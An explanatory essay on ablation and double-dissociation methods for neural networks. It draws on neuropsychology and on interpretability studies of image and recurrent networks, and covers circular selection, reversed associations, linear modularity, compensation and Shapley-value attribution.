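(Miao and Dobs print the face loss as 59.80 points, which does not match the two accuracies they give. It would make the proportion 65%.)

In percentage points, the face lesion lowered accuracy on the face task twice as much as the object lesion lowered it on the object task. As proportions of the original accuracy, the two losses are nearly equal. Measured by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, the face lesion did far more damage. The best scale depends on how a lesion does damage. Proportions make sense if it spoils a fixed share of the images that the network used to get right. If it instead takes a fixed amount of evidence away from every image, accuracy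 on an easy task with wide margins needs a larger lesion to fall as far, and ratios make more sense. Nobody knows which account fits a given network, and both could be wrong.

Proportions are still the sensible way to report these figures, because they prevent the most obvious mistake, reading 62 against 31 to mean that the face task depends on its filters twice as much as the object task does. But proportions don't establish whether a lesion harms one task more than another when the answer changes with the scale used.

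Step 6 avoids the problem because it compares scores only within the same task. If lesion A leaves face accuracy at 30% and lesion B leaves it at 85%, A harms face recognition more, whether the loss is measured in percentage points, as a proportion or as a ratio.

### Circular selection

If a researcher picks filters because removing them hurts face recognition, a large fall in face accuracy when they are removed is expected. It confirms that the selection worked but gives little evidence that the network has a separate system for faces.

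Part of the problem is circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to define what to test and then to test it. Testing on separate images removes the part of the loss that comes from chance in the ranking.

A large loss on task X is still expected with new images, however the network is organised, because a filter that really matters for faces will also matter for new faces. Suppose every filter in a layer serves faces and objects equally, but some filters are more important than others. Ranking the filters by how much removing each one reduces face accuracy would pick out the most important ones, and removing those would cause equally large drops in face and object accuracy on any set of images.

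The damage to objects is therefore the informative measurement, because the filters were not chosen to keep it small. In the imagined layer, performance on objects would collapse along with performance on faces. If performance on objects instead falls no further than it does after random ablation, the filters that matter most for faces are not the ones that matter most for objects.

This holds only if the researcher ranked the filters on faces alone. Some researchers might prefer to choose the filters with the largest difference between damage to faces and damage to objects, since these look the most specialised. That criterion also favours filters whose removal spares objects, so all four cells of the table depend on the selection, and it is essential to test on separate images.

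Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, dealt with circularity by never testing neurons on the task that had selected them. They worked with six language models and 46 tasks in four domains. For each task they estimated which neurons contributed most and took the top 0.1%. They then disabled these neurons by giving them the values they would have had on a slightly altered version of the problem, and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks. This gave 2,070 pairs of tasks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy:

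| Neurons chosen for a task in | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The first column of losses could have been near zero, because the task being tested was not used to select any of the neurons. Han and colleagues also compared the lesions and found that performance on each domain's tasks fell far more when they removed that domain's neurons than when they removed another's. The main weakness is that some tasks within a domain are very similar, such as arithmetic problems in different formats. Selecting neurons with one of these tasks and testing on another is only slightly different from testing on the original task.

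An image study could follow the same plan. It might choose filters by how much removing them impairs the network's ability to name celebrities, and then test whether the network without those filters can still detect when two photographs show the same stranger.

### Choosing units by what excites them

Another solution is to select units without measuring any damage. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) selected units with a method from brain imaging, where researchers locate a person's face region by showing faces and other pictures and finding the areas that respond more to the faces.

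The network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. It was trained only to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph and to keep the different parts of its output from duplicating one another. The researchers showed it pictures made for brain-imaging experiments and used statistical tests to find units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. The groups did not overlap. The units kept their preferences on a second set of 400 pictures, which were in colour rather than grey. An untrained network had some units that passed the first test, but their preferences did not carry over to the second set, so selectivity found on one set of pictures also needs to be checked on another.

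Since the network had learned no class names, Prince and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its final features. The classifier's five best guesses included the correct class for 61.5% of images on average. They then set all the face units throughout the network to zero, left the rest unchanged, and measured how much this accuracy shifted for each of ImageNet's thousand classes. They did the same for the other groups.

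ImageNet has no class for faces, so the researchers could not know in advance which classes would lose accuracy. Removing the face units most reduced accuracy on several dog breeds and on classes whose pictures often include people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing the scene units reduced accuracy on certain places and large objects. The researchers used one set of images to find the ten classes that each lesion damaged most, then measured the damage on other images. For the ten classes most sensitive to the face lesion, accuracy fell by 53.2 points without the face units but rose by 2.4 points without the scene units. The other groups showed similar patterns.

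This design avoids the main circularity because the face units were identified by their responses to faces. Removing them could have had no effect, if later layers didn't use their output, or could have harmed all classes equally. Choosing the ten worst-affected classes does select partly by damage, but using separate images corrects for chance in that selection. The 2.4-point rise under the scene lesion does not result from that choice.

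The results across all thousand classes also count against fragility as the explanation. If some classes were simply easier to disrupt, the damage from one lesion should have predicted the damage from another. But the correlation between the effects of the face and scene lesions was −0.21, and the average correlation over all pairs of lesions was 0.02. Random measurement error could weaken a positive correlation, but it would not normally make it clearly negative.

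Prince and colleagues then tested whether a unit group's normal activity predicts the effect of removing it. Classes that activated a group more strongly in the intact network tended to lose more accuracy when the group was removed, and the correlation between activity and change in accuracy averaged −0.57. When they instead removed the same number of random units from each layer, the damage hardly varied between classes and the correlation was almost zero.

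The random control matches the number of units but not the size of the disturbance. Face units are very active on pictures of faces and dogs, so setting them to zero changes the layer's activity a lot for those pictures and little for a picture of a bridge. A random group disturbs all classes to a similar extent. Some of the correlation and some of the dissociation could therefore arise because each lesion causes a larger disturbance in certain classes. The null proposed earlier for the bed filter, which moves each image's perturbation to other filters in the layer, would test this.

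Removing the word units most impaired recognition of insects, along with padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may contain too little text to reveal a deficit for words, or that units for thin-lined shapes serve both insects and letters. The dissociation is real under either explanation, but "word units" would be a poor name for the group under the second.

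### When the reverse case is missing

Some networks do not show the second half of a double dissociation. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, to repeat the sounds of English words. Psychologists think people repeat words by two routes. One retrieves familiar words from memory, and the other converts sounds piece by piece, which also works for invented words such as "quab". Some patients' errors point to damage in the first route, and others' point to damage in the second.

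Dager and colleagues removed the network's units one at a time and tested each of the 128 resulting damaged networks on 800 real words and 400 invented ones. If the network had developed two routes, some of these lesions should have caused more errors on real words and others more errors on invented words. Instead, all the damaged networks made similar numbers of errors on both, or somewhat more on invented words. The researchers describe this as at most a single dissociation, and possibly none.

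A resource artefact would produce the same pattern. The intact network repeated every real word correctly but only 97.25% of the invented ones, so the invented words were already harder, and mild damage of any kind should affect them first. Even a large loss can reveal little about the two routes. Without unit 49, the network made errors on up to 80% of both real and invented words, but inspecting the errors showed that it was stopping before the end of the word. This causes errors on long words of both kinds and has nothing to do with either route.

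Failing to find a double dissociation does not prove that the functions are inseparable, as Dager and colleagues acknowledge. Redundancy within each route could hide its role from single-unit ablation. It is also possible that the functions are separate but that no set of units belongs to either. Suppose a layer carries a face signal f and an object signal o, and two units combine them:

unit 1 = f + o

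unit 2 = f − o

Removing either unit damages the face and object signals equally. But the sum of the two units is 2f and their difference is 2o, so removing the sum deletes the face signal and leaves the object signal intact, with unit 1 at o and unit 2 at −o.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such combinations in recurrent networks trained on eleven simple laboratory tasks. For one pair of tasks, they scored each set of lesions with an index that rises with selective damage and falls with damage to the wrong task. In one network, which used the activation function tanh and so had units that could take positive and negative values, ablating groups of units gave an index of 0.00. Searching for better groups raised it only to 0.08. Ablating combinations of units gave 0.37 when the combinations had to be at right angles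 to each other, and 0.47 without that requirement.

In a network that used the softplus activation function instead, ablating groups of units was enough, with an index of 0.59. Softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU, so filters in the usual image networks may be closer to this case, although the evidence comes from small networks doing very different tasks. Searching through combinations also gives the researcher far more chances to find a pattern by luck than choosing among 512 filters does. Saha and colleagues therefore tested their lesions on data they had not used in the search.

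## What a double dissociation does and does not establish

A double dissociation between two groups of filters does not by itself establish that the network has one part dedicated to faces and another dedicated to objects. Researchers have found networks that show a double dissociation without having such parts, as well as networks that have separate parts for the two tasks even though no pair of groups shows a double dissociation.

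### Opposite deficits without dedicated parts

In the best-known counterexample, Plaut (1995, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*) damaged a model of reading, a network that turns the letters of a short word into its meaning. The meaning is represented as a set of features such as "has legs", "made of wood" or "relates to money". Connections from the letters through intermediate units produce a rough version of the meaning. A loop between the meaning units and "clean-up" units then corrects it over several cycles until the network settles on one word.

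Some of the words were concrete, such as "rope", and others were abstract, such as "role". Plaut and Shallice, who built the original model, had given the concrete words more features of meaning. These features also tend to occur together, so the loop learned to complete the meanings of concrete words better than those of abstract ones.

Davies describes two of the lesions:

| Connections removed | Result |
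|---|---|
| 20% of those from the letters to the intermediate units | Abstract words severely impaired, concrete words relatively spared |
| 70% of those from the meaning units to the clean-up units | Concrete words more impaired than abstract words |

Damage near the letters makes the rough version of the meaning worse for every word, but the loop can still recover many concrete words. Damage to the loop takes away the help that concrete words relied on most. Some people with brain damage read concrete words better than abstract ones, and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient with the opposite pattern in 1981. Although all the network's connections help process both kinds of word, someone who tested the two damaged networks like patients could easily conclude that reading has separate parts for concrete and abstract words.

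The lesions separated two pathways with different functions. One pathway produces an initial answer and the other corrects it, but nobody could have worked that out from a list of the words each lesion affected.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, note that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit, although damage to each pathway mainly produced one. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network without intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random. Damage between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the hundred networks did worse on concrete words. This is weaker evidence than a crossed result, because they compared the two kinds of word within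 each network and counted even small gaps.

Two tasks that rely on the same parts can also show a double dissociation. Imagine an image network with one set of filters for fine detail and another for overall shape, each with 100 units of resource. Recognising a face takes 80 units of detail and 40 of shape, and recognising an object takes 40 of detail and 80 of shape.

| Detail left | Shape left | Faces | Objects |
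|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | normal | normal |
| 60 | 100 | impaired | normal |
| 100 | 60 | normal | impaired |
| 20 | 100 | impaired | impaired |

Moderate damage to each set gives a perfect double dissociation, even though both tasks need both sets. A single resource could not produce this pattern, so the researcher would be right to infer two. But it would be a mistake to call the detail filters "face filters", and only heavier damage would reveal the mistake. Ablations are therefore worth repeating with larger groups of filters. If the filters are dedicated to faces, removing more of them should harm performance on objects no more than removing random groups of the same size.

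The two groups of filters may not even be distinct parts. Shallice's example was a pair of patients with blind spots in different places. One sees normally at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other shows the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but the cells for 9 and 15 degrees perform the same function in neighbouring parts of one continuous map. Filters can also vary continuously, for instance in the angle of the edges they respond to. Removing the near-vertical ones might impair recognition of lighthouses but not bridges, and removing the near-horizontal ones might do the opposite, even if no boundary in the layer separates two kinds of filter.

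### Specialised by degrees

A part can also favour one task without being dedicated to it. The fusiform face area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, and the visual word form area has a similar preference for words. Plaut and Behrmann (2011), in *Complementary neural representations for faces and words*, accept these preferences but doubt that either region is dedicated. The face area also responds to houses and cars, and the word area to checkerboards and pictures of objects. Two patients with prosopagnosia took an extra 104 and 241 milliseconds per letter to read a word aloud, compared with about 10 for healthy readers.

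Plaut and Behrmann support their shared-network account, in which experience specialises brain regions by degrees, with a simulation where an artificial neural network learns both tasks through a common mechanism. The representations of faces and words partly cooperate and partly compete as they form, which produces specialisation like that found in the brain. This shows that such specialisation doesn't require separate modules from the start, though it may have arisen in the brain in some other way. The differences of degree among the 64 stroke patients fit the shared-network account, but they also fit separate mechanisms that large lesions damage together.

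A cut-off can make gradual specialisation look like a sharp division. Miao and Dobs's rule, which counts the top 20% of the layer's filters as face filters, would produce a group of face filters even if importance for faces declined smoothly across the layer. A graph of how much removing each filter damages performance on both tasks would show whether there is a natural break near 20%.

### One process that can fail in two ways

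Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce a double dissociation. Shallice's argument assumes that losing some of a resource never improves performance. Without that assumption, a single quantity could be too low for one task and too high for another.

In an experiment Davies describes, Christopher Kello and colleagues produced opposite deficits in a trained network by changing one number, the gain, which multiplies the total input to each intermediate unit. With the gain at 1, the network gave the right output for everything it had been trained on. With a lower gain, it did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules it had learned, and with a higher gain it did better on the exceptions.

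Ablation could produce a double dissociation between faces and objects even if neither group of filters carries any information about them. Suppose the filters in group A mostly raise activity in the next layer and those in group B mostly lower it. Removing A then makes activity there too low, and removing B makes it too high. If low activity hurts performance on faces and high activity hurts performance on objects, the result is a double dissociation. Replacing the filters' outputs with their means reduces this risk because it keeps the average input to the next layer the same.

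Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a stronger pattern, called a reversed association. It needs at least three conditions. Scores on the two tasks must change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. Kadlec and van Rooij, who adopt this framework, say that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes.

In an ablation experiment, removing both groups at once can supply the extra condition. The percentages below are invented:

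| Filters removed | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Group A | 40 | 90 |
| Group B | 90 | 40 |
| Both, if they only shift activity in opposite directions | about 90 | about 90 |
| Both, if they contribute to two processes | 35 | 35 |

If A and B only push activity up and down, the effects of removing both should roughly cancel out. If they contribute to different processes, both tasks should fail. In that case, both scores fall when we go from removing A alone to removing both groups, but they move in opposite directions when we go from removing A to removing B. This pattern is a reversed association. The experiment takes only one more run through the test images, but it shows only that there are at least two processes, and the imaginary filters for detail and shape would produce the same result.

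Van Orden, Pennington and Stone raised a different objection in *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001). The method needs patients with pure deficits, but researchers need a theory of the mind's modules to decide which deficits are pure. When a supposedly pure case turns out to have another impairment, they can look for a purer case or propose another module, so no case counts against the assumption that modules exist. An ablation study can avoid much of this problem by choosing the filters and images in advance. The problem returns if a researcher finds that the "face" lesion also impairs recognition of dogs and then decides that dogs' faces should count as faces.

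### A dissociation as evidence

Davies accepts that double dissociations prove nothing about modules, but replies that they don't need to. He and Max Coltheart hold that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, look for the best explanation of their evidence. Networks such as Plaut's matter because they add serious rival explanations. A double dissociation can still make separate modules more probable than they were before.

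A double dissociation makes separate modules more probable, but how much more depends on how often the result would occur without them. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argued that the apparent double dissociations in their network were only the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers randomly damage enough copies of a network, a few will happen to do badly on one task and a few on the other.

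Plunkett and Bandelow later measured how rare these cases are, as Davies reports. They trained a network with a single route to produce plurals and past tenses, including regular verbs such as "walk" and irregular ones such as "go". They then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. A task counted as intact if the copy kept at least 95% of its original performance and as impaired if it kept no more than half. By this standard, 126 copies had lost irregular verbs but not regular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. The probability that two randomly chosen copies form a double dissociation is therefore about

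2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

This double dissociation occurs in a network with no separate route for either kind of verb. It does not contradict Shallice's argument, because the network's connections are not interchangeable units of one resource, and different random lesions remove different connections.

Bayes' theorem gives the effect on the odds that a system has two routes:

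odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the result with two routes / probability with one route)

Nobody has measured the first of these probabilities in a matching two-route network. If it were 1 in 100,000, the result would multiply the odds of two routes by about 7.5. Someone who started with those odds at 1 to 20 would end at about 0.37 to 1, and should still think a single route is more likely. Someone who started with even odds should now be fairly confident of two routes.

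The ratio of 126 to 1 is also informative because, as Plunkett and Bandelow note, single-route accounts predict that one dissociation will be more common than the other, whereas modular accounts make no such prediction. Readers could not see such an imbalance in an ablation study that reported only its clearest example in each direction.

Researchers can remove random groups of filters from the same layer of an image network to measure how often chance produces a crossed result of a given size. Juola and Plunkett's objection has little force when researchers choose two groups using one set of images and test them once on another, but far more when they search thousands of pairs of groups and report the best. Nick Chater, who is more sceptical than Davies about double dissociation as a general method, also concludes that researchers must judge each case on its merits and in light of other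 evidence.

Calling a group of filters "face filters" requires evidence from more than two tasks. Teuber's example of the temporal lobes had the same limitation, because he had evidence that they served visual but not tactile discrimination, and none about recognising patterns of sound. Likewise, a group whose removal impairs performance on faces but not on objects might also be needed to recognise handwriting or judge the texture of cloth. Until someone has tested such tasks, it is safer to say that these filters matter much more for faces than for objects.

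### Signals that no single filter carries

If ablating filters does not produce a double dissociation, the two functions may still be separate. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules. One reason ablation can miss separate functions in a neural network is that a function may belong to a combination of filters. For example, one filter may carry the sum of a face signal and an object signal, and another may carry their difference.

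Consider a layer with two filters. Each image gives two outputs, which are the coordinates of a point on a graph with one axis for each filter. Outputs here are measured from each filter's average, so they can be negative. A direction on this graph is a fixed mixture of the two filters. Suppose the network calculates its evidence for a face, f, and for an object, o, as

f = 0.8 × filter 1 + 0.6 × filter 2

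o = −0.6 × filter 1 + 0.8 × filter 2

| Image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | f | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Object alone | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Face and object | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Setting filter 1 to its average changes the face image from (4, 3) to (0, 3). This lowers the face evidence from 5 to 1.8 and creates false evidence of 2.4 for an object. Setting filter 2 to its average also damages both signals.

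A researcher can instead rotate the axes by about 37 degrees, so that one lies along f and the other along o. For the image with both a face and an object, the researcher sets f to 0, leaves o at 5 and converts back to filter outputs. The result is (−3, 4), the same as for the object alone. This removes the face signal and preserves the object signal, although it changes both filters' outputs.

Rotation keeps the axes at right angles, but the network's signals may not lie at right angles to each other. If filter 1 outputs f + o and filter 2 outputs o, the directions for f and o are only 45 degrees apart. The network calculates f by subtracting filter 2 from filter 1, so removing filter 2 leaves it with f + o instead of f. No rotation can separate the two signals, but a general linear map can, because it allows axes at other angles and can stretch them by different amounts.

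### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues use these three ways of choosing axes to define three levels of modularity:

- **Unit-level:** each function has its own set of units.
- **Orthogonal:** the functions separate after a rotation.
- **Linear:** the functions separate after a general linear map that can be reversed and has a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

Each level includes the ones before it. At all three, the method divides the layer's activity into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder. In their recurrent networks, it searches for a division in which each part contains enough information to do its own task. Saha and colleagues then delete one part at every time step and measure accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index is

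smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

or zero if this is negative. If deleting A costs its own task 40 points and the other task 3, while deleting B costs its own task 35 and the other 3, the index is 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32.

A positive index guarantees a crossed result, but a crossed result can have an index of zero. Suppose deleting A lowers the score on task X by 50 points and on task Y by 10, while deleting B lowers X by 20 and Y by 15. Deleting A harms X more than deleting B does, and deleting B harms Y more than deleting A does. The index is still zero, because the smaller intended loss (15) is less than the larger unintended loss (20). An index of zero therefore does not rule out a double dissociation in Shallice's sense.

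Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks had 256 units and were over 95% accurate on every task. The two tasks behind the indices for tanh and softplus had no computations in common. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. The table adds the softplus network's indices after rotation and after a general linear map:

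| Activation function | Single units | After rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The units' normal activity suggested the same difference. Based on how much each unit's output varied during each task, 74% of softplus units were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% of tanh units.

The learned linear map did not separate tasks that shared their main computation, as it might have if it were flexible enough to separate anything. The index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052, even with the best settings. Saha and colleagues ran further controls on ten networks that received noisy images of moving coloured dots and had to report either the motion or the colour. Ablating units or rotated directions gave an index near zero, while the learned linear map averaged 0.26. Random maps with the same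 amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps learned from shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The 0.26 is a strong result because the index could hardly exceed 0.37, given that the task had two possible answers and the networks were right about 87% of the time.

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion part | 51% | 84% |
| Colour part | 85% | 56% |
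| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

Even here, the two functions were not wholly separate, because deleting the remainder harmed both.

Saha and colleagues also found the single directions that best predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a point. A network may therefore not need information in the form in which a researcher can read it. Likewise, showing that a filter's output predicts the presence of a face would not establish that the network relies on that filter to recognise faces.

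### Content and style in image networks

The evidence from image networks is less direct. Saha and colleagues studied Swin-Base, an image transformer, using photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings. They defined content as the scene and its objects, and style as colours, texture and artistic manner. They learned the maps from 800 photographs combined with 800 styles, and tested them on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. Each of the 10,000 test images shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

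Each test image has two sets of 99 nearest neighbours, one found using only the style part of the network's activity and the other using only the content part. The style ratio is the share of same-style neighbours in the style set divided by their share in the content set. The content ratio is the share of same-content neighbours in the content set divided by their share in the style set. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

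| How the activity was divided | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| By units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| After rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| After a general linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

With shuffled labels, the ratios stayed close to 1 at every level. General linear maps also separated content from style in VGG-16, with ratios of 11.1 and 3.8, but barely did so in ResNet-50, where both ratios were about 1.2. A null result from a filter-level test may therefore miss a separation in one network and be roughly correct for another.

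These figures measure how well each part finds similar images. Saha and colleagues did not test whether Swin-Base loses the ability to recognise objects when its content part is deleted, though they name this as a natural next step. The results show that information about content and style is separable, but not that the network's recognition of objects depends on one part and not the other. The motion and colour directions give reason not to assume this dependence.

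### What a test on filters can miss or overstate

The two-filter example can produce all the possible outcomes of an ablation experiment. The angle between the filters' axes and the signals' directions determines how much of each signal disappears with each filter:

| Angle | Filter 1 removed: loss of f, loss of o | Filter 2 removed: loss of f, loss of o |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
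| 37° | 64%, 36% | 36%, 64% |
| 45° | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

The face and object signals are equally separate at every angle. Ablating filters reveals this separation perfectly at 0 degrees but not at all at 45 degrees, where a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network handles faces and objects together. At 37 degrees, the result is crossed, and the researcher might call filter 1 a face filter even though ablating it also removes more than a third of the object signal.

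A search through directions could correct the mistake at 45 degrees, provided the researcher tests it on new images and with shuffled labels. It would not justify calling either one a face filter or an object filter, because the face direction would be a mixture of both filters, and each would still contribute to recognising objects.

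## Checking whether other filters hide or repair the loss

A filter can matter to a network and still cause no drop in accuracy when a researcher removes it, because the rest of the network makes up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation. It can happen through three different processes, and each needs its own test:

| What makes up for the loss | What changes in the network | Counterpart in the brain |
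|---|---|---|
| Other filters already carry the same information | Nothing | Overlapping systems |
| Later filters respond differently to the altered input | Their outputs, immediately | Remote effects of a lesion |
| Retraining adapts the remaining filters | Their weights, over time | Reorganisation |

### Duplicates that existed before the damage

In monkeys, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each start the quick eye movements called saccades. Bell and Bultitude (2018) recount in *Methods matter* that destroying either structure disturbs these movements only briefly, while destroying both disturbs them permanently. An experimenter who tested one structure at a time, after the animals had recovered, would conclude that saccades required neither structure.

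Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, describe a similar case in hearing. Silencing primary auditory cortex severely impaired the ability to locate sounds only when experimenters also silenced a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone. Researchers had often attributed deficits of this size to the loss of primary auditory cortex.

The equivalent test for filters a and b takes three ablations: a alone, b alone, and both together. If D is the accuracy drop in each case, the interaction is

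I(a,b) = D(ab) − D(a) − D(b)

Suppose the intact network classifies 90% of images correctly, and 50% without both filters. Several arrangements could produce this joint drop of 40 points:

| Arrangement | D(a) | D(b) | D(ab) | I(a,b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Separate contributions | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Links in a chain, which fails without either | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |

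All three pairs are worth 40 points to the network, but a ranking by single drops would put the duplicates at the bottom.

Richard Meyes and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing some pairs of units lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two single removals. For example, removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6, but more than half of the sixes were classified correctly after either removal alone and misclassified after both. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, which was more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone (3.14 and 0.45).

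A positive interaction suggests that either filter is enough for the right answer, but the two may still respond to different things. Suppose that on 40% of the test images, "bedroom" leads the runner-up by 5, and a bed filter and a lamp filter each contribute 3 to that lead. Removing one filter leaves "bedroom" ahead by 2, while removing both puts it behind by 1. Accuracy therefore doesn't drop when either filter is removed alone, but drops by 40 points when both are removed, exactly as it would for duplicates. To find out whether the filters carry the same information, the researcher has to compare their feature maps on the same images.

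Removing two parts can also do extra damage for reasons other than redundancy. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which monkeys had mild trouble recognising objects after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, and serious trouble after losing both. Removing these structures by suction had also damaged the cortex nearby, although the result at first seemed to show that the two structures were responsible for recognition memory. Later experiments found similar deficits after damage to that cortex alone, and none when a toxin destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus but spared the cortex.

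Ablating a filter does not damage neighbouring filters in this way. But removing two filters usually disturbs the next layer more than removing one, so the joint ablation needs its own size-matched null.

Another difficulty is the number of pairs, which reaches 32,640 in a layer of 256 filters. Testing every pair can also miss shared information, because if three filters carry the same information, removing any two of them still does nothing. One way to narrow the search is to group the filters first. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped filters by the strength of the connections between them, or by how closely their outputs rose and fell together. They then removed each group from one layer at a time. In VGG-16, but not in ResNet-18, removing these groups did more damage on average than removing random groups of the same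 size from the same layer.

### Dividing a joint loss among filters

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives each filter a share of the joint loss. Imagine removing the filters one after another and recording how far accuracy falls as each one goes. A filter's Shapley value is its average fall over every possible order. With two duplicates, there are only two orders:

| Order of removal | Fall when a goes | Fall when b goes |
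|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0 | 40 |
| b, then a | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

Each duplicate gets 20 points, although each single drop was 0, and the two shares add up to the joint drop. For n filters, the general formula is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S and i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other filters. V is the network's accuracy when only the filters in brackets are working, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets the same size as S.

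The Shapley value does not show how the filters work together. Each filter gets 20 points whether the filters are duplicates, separate contributors or links in a chain, so only the pair test distinguishes duplicates from the other two.

Neuroscientists came to this method because they had doubts about single lesions. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded that even simple neuronal systems require experiments with several lesions at once. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) used the Shapley value to analyse such experiments.

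In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared the two approaches on a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Silencing one unit, neuron 0, had almost no effect, yet this neuron had the highest Shapley value. Cutting the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the whole neuron also removes that connection. This may be because the neuron sends misleading signals when it can no longer regulate itself, whereas a silenced neuron sends none.

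Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs in which a second lesion restored performance that the first had disrupted. In animals, this is called the Sprague effect. If removing a lowers performance by 30 points, removing b has no effect and removing both lowers it by 5, the interaction is −25. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that double dissociations can go wrong in the same way because they also rely on damaging one part at a time.

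In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the method to Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 17,216 filters. They replaced each removed filter's output with its mean and did not retrain the network. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. For the four classes they examined, including zebras and dumbbells, they also found more damaging sets of filters by ranking filters by Shapley value than by the accuracy lost when each was removed alone.

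An exact calculation for Inception-v3 would have to cover 2 to the power of 17,216 combinations of filters. Ghorbani and Zou sampled about 3,000 random removal orders and measured accuracy on 128 images at a time. They abandoned each order once the network had practically stopped working, and spent most of their effort on filters that might belong in the top 100. This still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 cores each. (They put the total at about 45 million forward passes, but 3,000 orders with 1,500 removals each come to 4.5 million.) Removing each filter once would take only 17,216 measurements.

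In a network of this size, duplicates get far less credit than the two-filter example suggests. Inception-v3 breaks down after losing about 10% of its filters at random, so removing a filter makes a difference only if it is among the first 10% removed. Suppose that, until the breakdown, removing a certain filter always causes a 40-point drop. The filter is among the first 10% in one removal order out of ten, so its Shapley value is about 4. If it has a duplicate, removing it causes the drop only when both are among the first 10% and the duplicate was removed earlier. That happens in about one order out of 200, so its value is about 0.2. To test a suspected pair of duplicates, it is therefore better to calculate Shapley values for those two alone and leave every other filter in place.

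### Later filters that respond immediately

Damage to one part of a brain can change activity in distant parts, even those not directly connected to it. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021) temporarily inactivated the primary motor cortex of monkeys while recording from the ventral premotor cortex. Activity there reorganised rapidly in both hemispheres.

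Such remote effects can make a part look more important than it is. A zebra finch sings with the help of a brain region called HVC, which is connected to another region called Nif. In an experiment by Otchy and colleagues (2015), which Bell and Bultitude describe, temporarily silencing Nif spoiled the song and altered HVC's activity. Permanently destroying Nif did the same at first, but over the next day or two HVC's activity returned to normal and the song recovered. The sudden loss of Nif had spoiled the song by disrupting HVC.

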